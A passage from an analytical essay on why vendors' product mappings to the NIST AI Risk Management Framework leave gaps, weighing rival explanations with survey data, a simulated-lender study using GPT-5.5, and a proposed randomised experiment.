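The effect depends on how NIST interprets the instruction, which names the framework but not the Generative AI Profile. NIST might rewrite Govern 3.1, on having a diverse team inform decisions, but keep Measure 2.11, on testing for fairness and bias. More than a year after the instruction, NIST still describes version 1.0 as under revision.

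The text of version 1.0 hasn't changed, so a revision can't explain why vendors' tables have gaps when compared with it. The plan could still have influenced vendors who expect the changes. A company that sells to federal agencies has little reason to build a product for an outcome that NIST may soon delete.

Deletions would also make vendors' coverage claims look better. If NIST removed three outcomes that had no Microsoft setting, EPC Group's claimed coverage would rise from 47 of 72 outcomes (65 per cent) to 47 of 69 (68 per cent) without any change to the software.

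The plan also calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems and for better ways to evaluate them, which could eventually lead to products for risks that few products address today. For now, much of NIST's new AI guidance concerns security, which is also where vendors sell the most. This makes it hard to tell how much of companies' interest in security comes from the government and how much from vendors.

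### Risks that are hard to measure

Some gaps may exist because vendors can't honestly sell tests that nobody knows how to build. NIST's roadmap for the AI framework lists better methods for evaluating AI risks as a priority, along with guidance on how much risk to tolerate. NIST also wants to find out how well the framework works.

This work is ongoing. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST would use exclusive data to grade AI models in selected areas. NIST also invited comments until October on a framework for evaluating AI systems.

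Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, finds that no standardised data exists for tracking fairness, privacy or explainability over time. It also cites research in which improving one of these qualities made another worse. A bank could therefore raise its privacy score while its loan decisions became less fair, and have no agreed way to decide whether the change was worthwhile.

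Privacy is on that list even though it is among the areas with the most products. Vendors get around the problem by measuring something narrower, such as how many account numbers a filter blocked last week. That count is useful, but it doesn't show how well the company protects people's privacy. Poor measurement seems to limit what vendors can prove about a product more than their ability to sell it.

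A vendor's table may also have no match for a risk that has been measured. Stanford HAI reports a benchmark on which 26 leading models had hallucination rates from 22 to 94 per cent, yet Google's mapping has no setting for confabulation. One reason may be that a general benchmark doesn't measure how often a particular hospital's chatbot gives patients wrong information. To measure that, the hospital would need to write its own test questions and have a doctor check the answers.

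The measurement explanation is more convincing for effects on society. To measure how many jobs an AI system eliminated, a company would have to estimate how many people it would have employed without the system. To measure effects on the concentration of power, it would need data from far outside its business.

### What developers know and deployers don't

A bank that rents a language model will have blanks in its table for work that only the developer can do, because no vendor can supply information that the developer keeps secret. This problem may be getting worse. Stanford HAI reports that developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in what they disclose about training data and their models' effects after release.

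Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that developers and deployers should divide responsibility according to what each knows. The developer understands the model's dangerous abilities, so it should decide whether the model is safe to release. The deployer knows its contracts, local laws and customers, so it should have the final say on particular actions, such as sending data to another company. This division is sensible, although Wang has an interest in giving deployers more control because he works for a company and promotes his own system for recording these decisions.

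This explanation doesn't account for all the gaps. The bank doesn't need the developer's secrets to decide whether to use AI for loans, consult the people who might be rejected, or make an executive responsible. It has all the authority it needs to achieve these outcomes, yet products do little to support them either.

### What companies do without a vendor's table

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, tested how staff might use the NIST framework directly. They had the language model GPT-5.5, rather than real staff, play four employees of a consumer lender: a top executive, the executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager, and the person responsible for the AI system.

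Each simulated employee dealt with two AI systems: a conventional model that scores the risk of lending to an applicant, and a language-model assistant that helps staff assess applications. There were three problems for each system: a borderline rejection with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a legally protected group, and staff who relied too much on the system. Five answers for each combination of employee, system and problem gave 4 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 120 answers.

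A language model then scored each answer. To get full marks for governance value, an answer had to improve the lender's ability to notice problems, make decisions or correct mistakes. To get full marks for reducing risk, it also had to explain how the action would make harm less likely or less severe.

All 120 answers turned the framework into tasks suited to the employee's role, but only 57 got full marks for governance value and 22 for reducing risk. All 30 of the top executive's answers got full marks for governance value, compared with 18 for the line executive, 6 for the middle manager and 3 for the system's owner. Junior staff proposed sensible monitoring and documentation but often couldn't connect it to anyone with the power to change or stop the system.

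The type of system mattered too. For the conventional model, 17 of 60 answers got full marks for reducing risk, compared with 5 of 60 for the assistant. None of the 20 answers about overreliance on the assistant got full marks. A lender can adjust the conventional model's scores and thresholds more easily than it can change its employees' habits.

These results suggest that a company could read NIST's own text and still produce mostly paperwork, with no vendor involved. But they come from one language model, whose answers may differ from what employees would do. Simons and Broniatowski acknowledge this and call for tests with people. They also note that the simulated staff knew unusually well who was responsible for what.

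The scoring favoured executives because an answer couldn't get full marks for governance value without a clear link to someone with authority. GPT-5.5 may also have been trained on vendors' guides, in which case vendors influenced the answers. The experiment had no comparison group that received a product mapping, so it can't show whether a mapping would have helped or done harm. Researchers could easily add such a group by including a vendor's table in half of the prompts.

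Surveys suggest that many organisations are only beginning to manage AI risk. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 professionals in 2026. According to BriefGlance's *AI Adoption Surges, But ROI and Governance Lag in 2026 ISACA Survey* (2026), 38 per cent of organisations had a formal AI policy, up from 28 per cent in 2025, and 25 per cent had no active policy. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that only 11 per cent of respondents strongly agreed that organisations pay enough attention to ethical standards for AI.

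Stanford HAI reports better figures, with the share of businesses that have no responsible AI policy falling from 24 to 11 per cent. The two surveys probably reached different kinds of organisation. A company with no policy might do nothing without a vendor's table, so even a narrow table could be an improvement, as the Cyber Essentials scheme appears to be for basic security.

In Stanford HAI's data, 33 per cent of organisations named the NIST framework as an influence on their responsible AI work, so product mappings of that framework probably have little to do with gaps at most of the others. The most common obstacles were a lack of knowledge (59 per cent) and a lack of money (48 per cent). A vendor's table might help with the lack of knowledge, but buying the product could make the shortage of money worse.

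McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations, found that for almost every type of risk, fewer organisations were working to reduce the risk than considered it relevant. The difference was especially large for personal privacy and intellectual property. The privacy result fits poorly with the narrowing claim, because if products determined which risks companies manage, privacy should have had one of the smallest differences.

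McKinsey also found that organisations with a clearly responsible person or team averaged 2.6 on its four-level maturity scale, compared with 1.8 for those without one. This fits the simulated lender, where authority made a large difference. But well-run companies may be more likely both to assign responsibility and to adopt the other practices on McKinsey's scale. McKinsey doesn't separate companies that use governance software from those that don't, so its survey can't show the software's effect.

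### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about when the gaps appeared, which companies have them, and what happens to budgets after a company buys a product mapping.

| Explanation | Did the gaps exist before the products? | Are they smaller at companies without a vendor? | What happens to budgets after the purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors narrow attention | They were smaller | Yes | Money and staff time move away from unmapped risks |
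| The guidance is uneven | Yes | No | Little changes until the guidance does |
| Governments remove topics | They grow after the government acts | No | Little changes until the government acts |
| Some risks are hard to measure | Yes | No | Little changes until a good test exists |
| Developers hold the information | Yes | No, but they are smaller at companies that build their own models | Little changes |
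| Companies would do little anyway | Yes | No, they are probably larger | Total spending rises, with no cut for unmapped risks |

Researchers could start on the first column with existing data. NIST released version 1.0 of the framework in January 2023, so vendors can't have mapped their products to the finished version before then. If federal documents from 2020 to 2022 already favoured security over social harms, those mappings can't have caused that imbalance. Hung and colleagues have the documents but report their results for the whole period together.

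Several explanations could be true at once. NIST might say little about a risk because it is hard to measure, a vendor might then leave the risk out of its table, and a company might assume the table is complete. In that case, the vendor would have made an existing gap worse.

### A study that could tell them apart

An experiment could separate the vendor's influence from the other causes. Researchers would recruit companies that use AI but have no governance platform, and randomly assign them to three groups:

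- The first group gets NIST's framework and some help from an adviser.
- The second gets the same help plus a governance platform with the vendor's usual product mapping.
- The third gets the same help and platform, but its mapping keeps NIST's full wording, labels partial matches, and shows every outcome that has no product.

If the second group neglected unmapped risks more than the first, the product would be the cause. If the third group did better than the second, the cause would be how the vendor presented the table, which would be easy to fix. If all three groups had the same gaps, the cause would probably be something else.

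The researchers would collect records of each company's spending, staff hours, risks and any decisions to delay or stop a system, before the experiment and again a year later. Assessors who didn't know which group a company belonged to would judge the quality of the work.

Suppose companies with the usual mapping cut their time on unmapped outcomes from 400 hours a year to 300, while companies without a platform went from 400 to 380. The product would then account for about 80 of the 100 lost hours. If time on mapped outcomes rose by a similar amount, that would be strong evidence that companies had shifted effort from unmapped outcomes to mapped ones. If time on unmapped outcomes fell equally in both groups, that would seriously weaken the narrowing claim.

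The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose 60 per cent of companies without the platform kept at least one unmapped risk in their registers, compared with 40 per cent of those with the usual mapping. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the standard level of statistical significance, researchers would need nearly 100 companies in each of the three groups, or about 300 in total. They would also have to ask the companies without the platform whether they had read vendors' tables, since anyone can find these online.

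NIST's revision allows an easier test of the government's influence. Researchers could save companies' risk registers and vendors' tables now, then check them again after NIST publishes the new version. If companies dropped a topic that NIST had deleted, whether or not they used a vendor, the change in the framework would be the likely cause. If they kept the topic until their vendor removed it from its table, the vendor's table would matter more than NIST's text.
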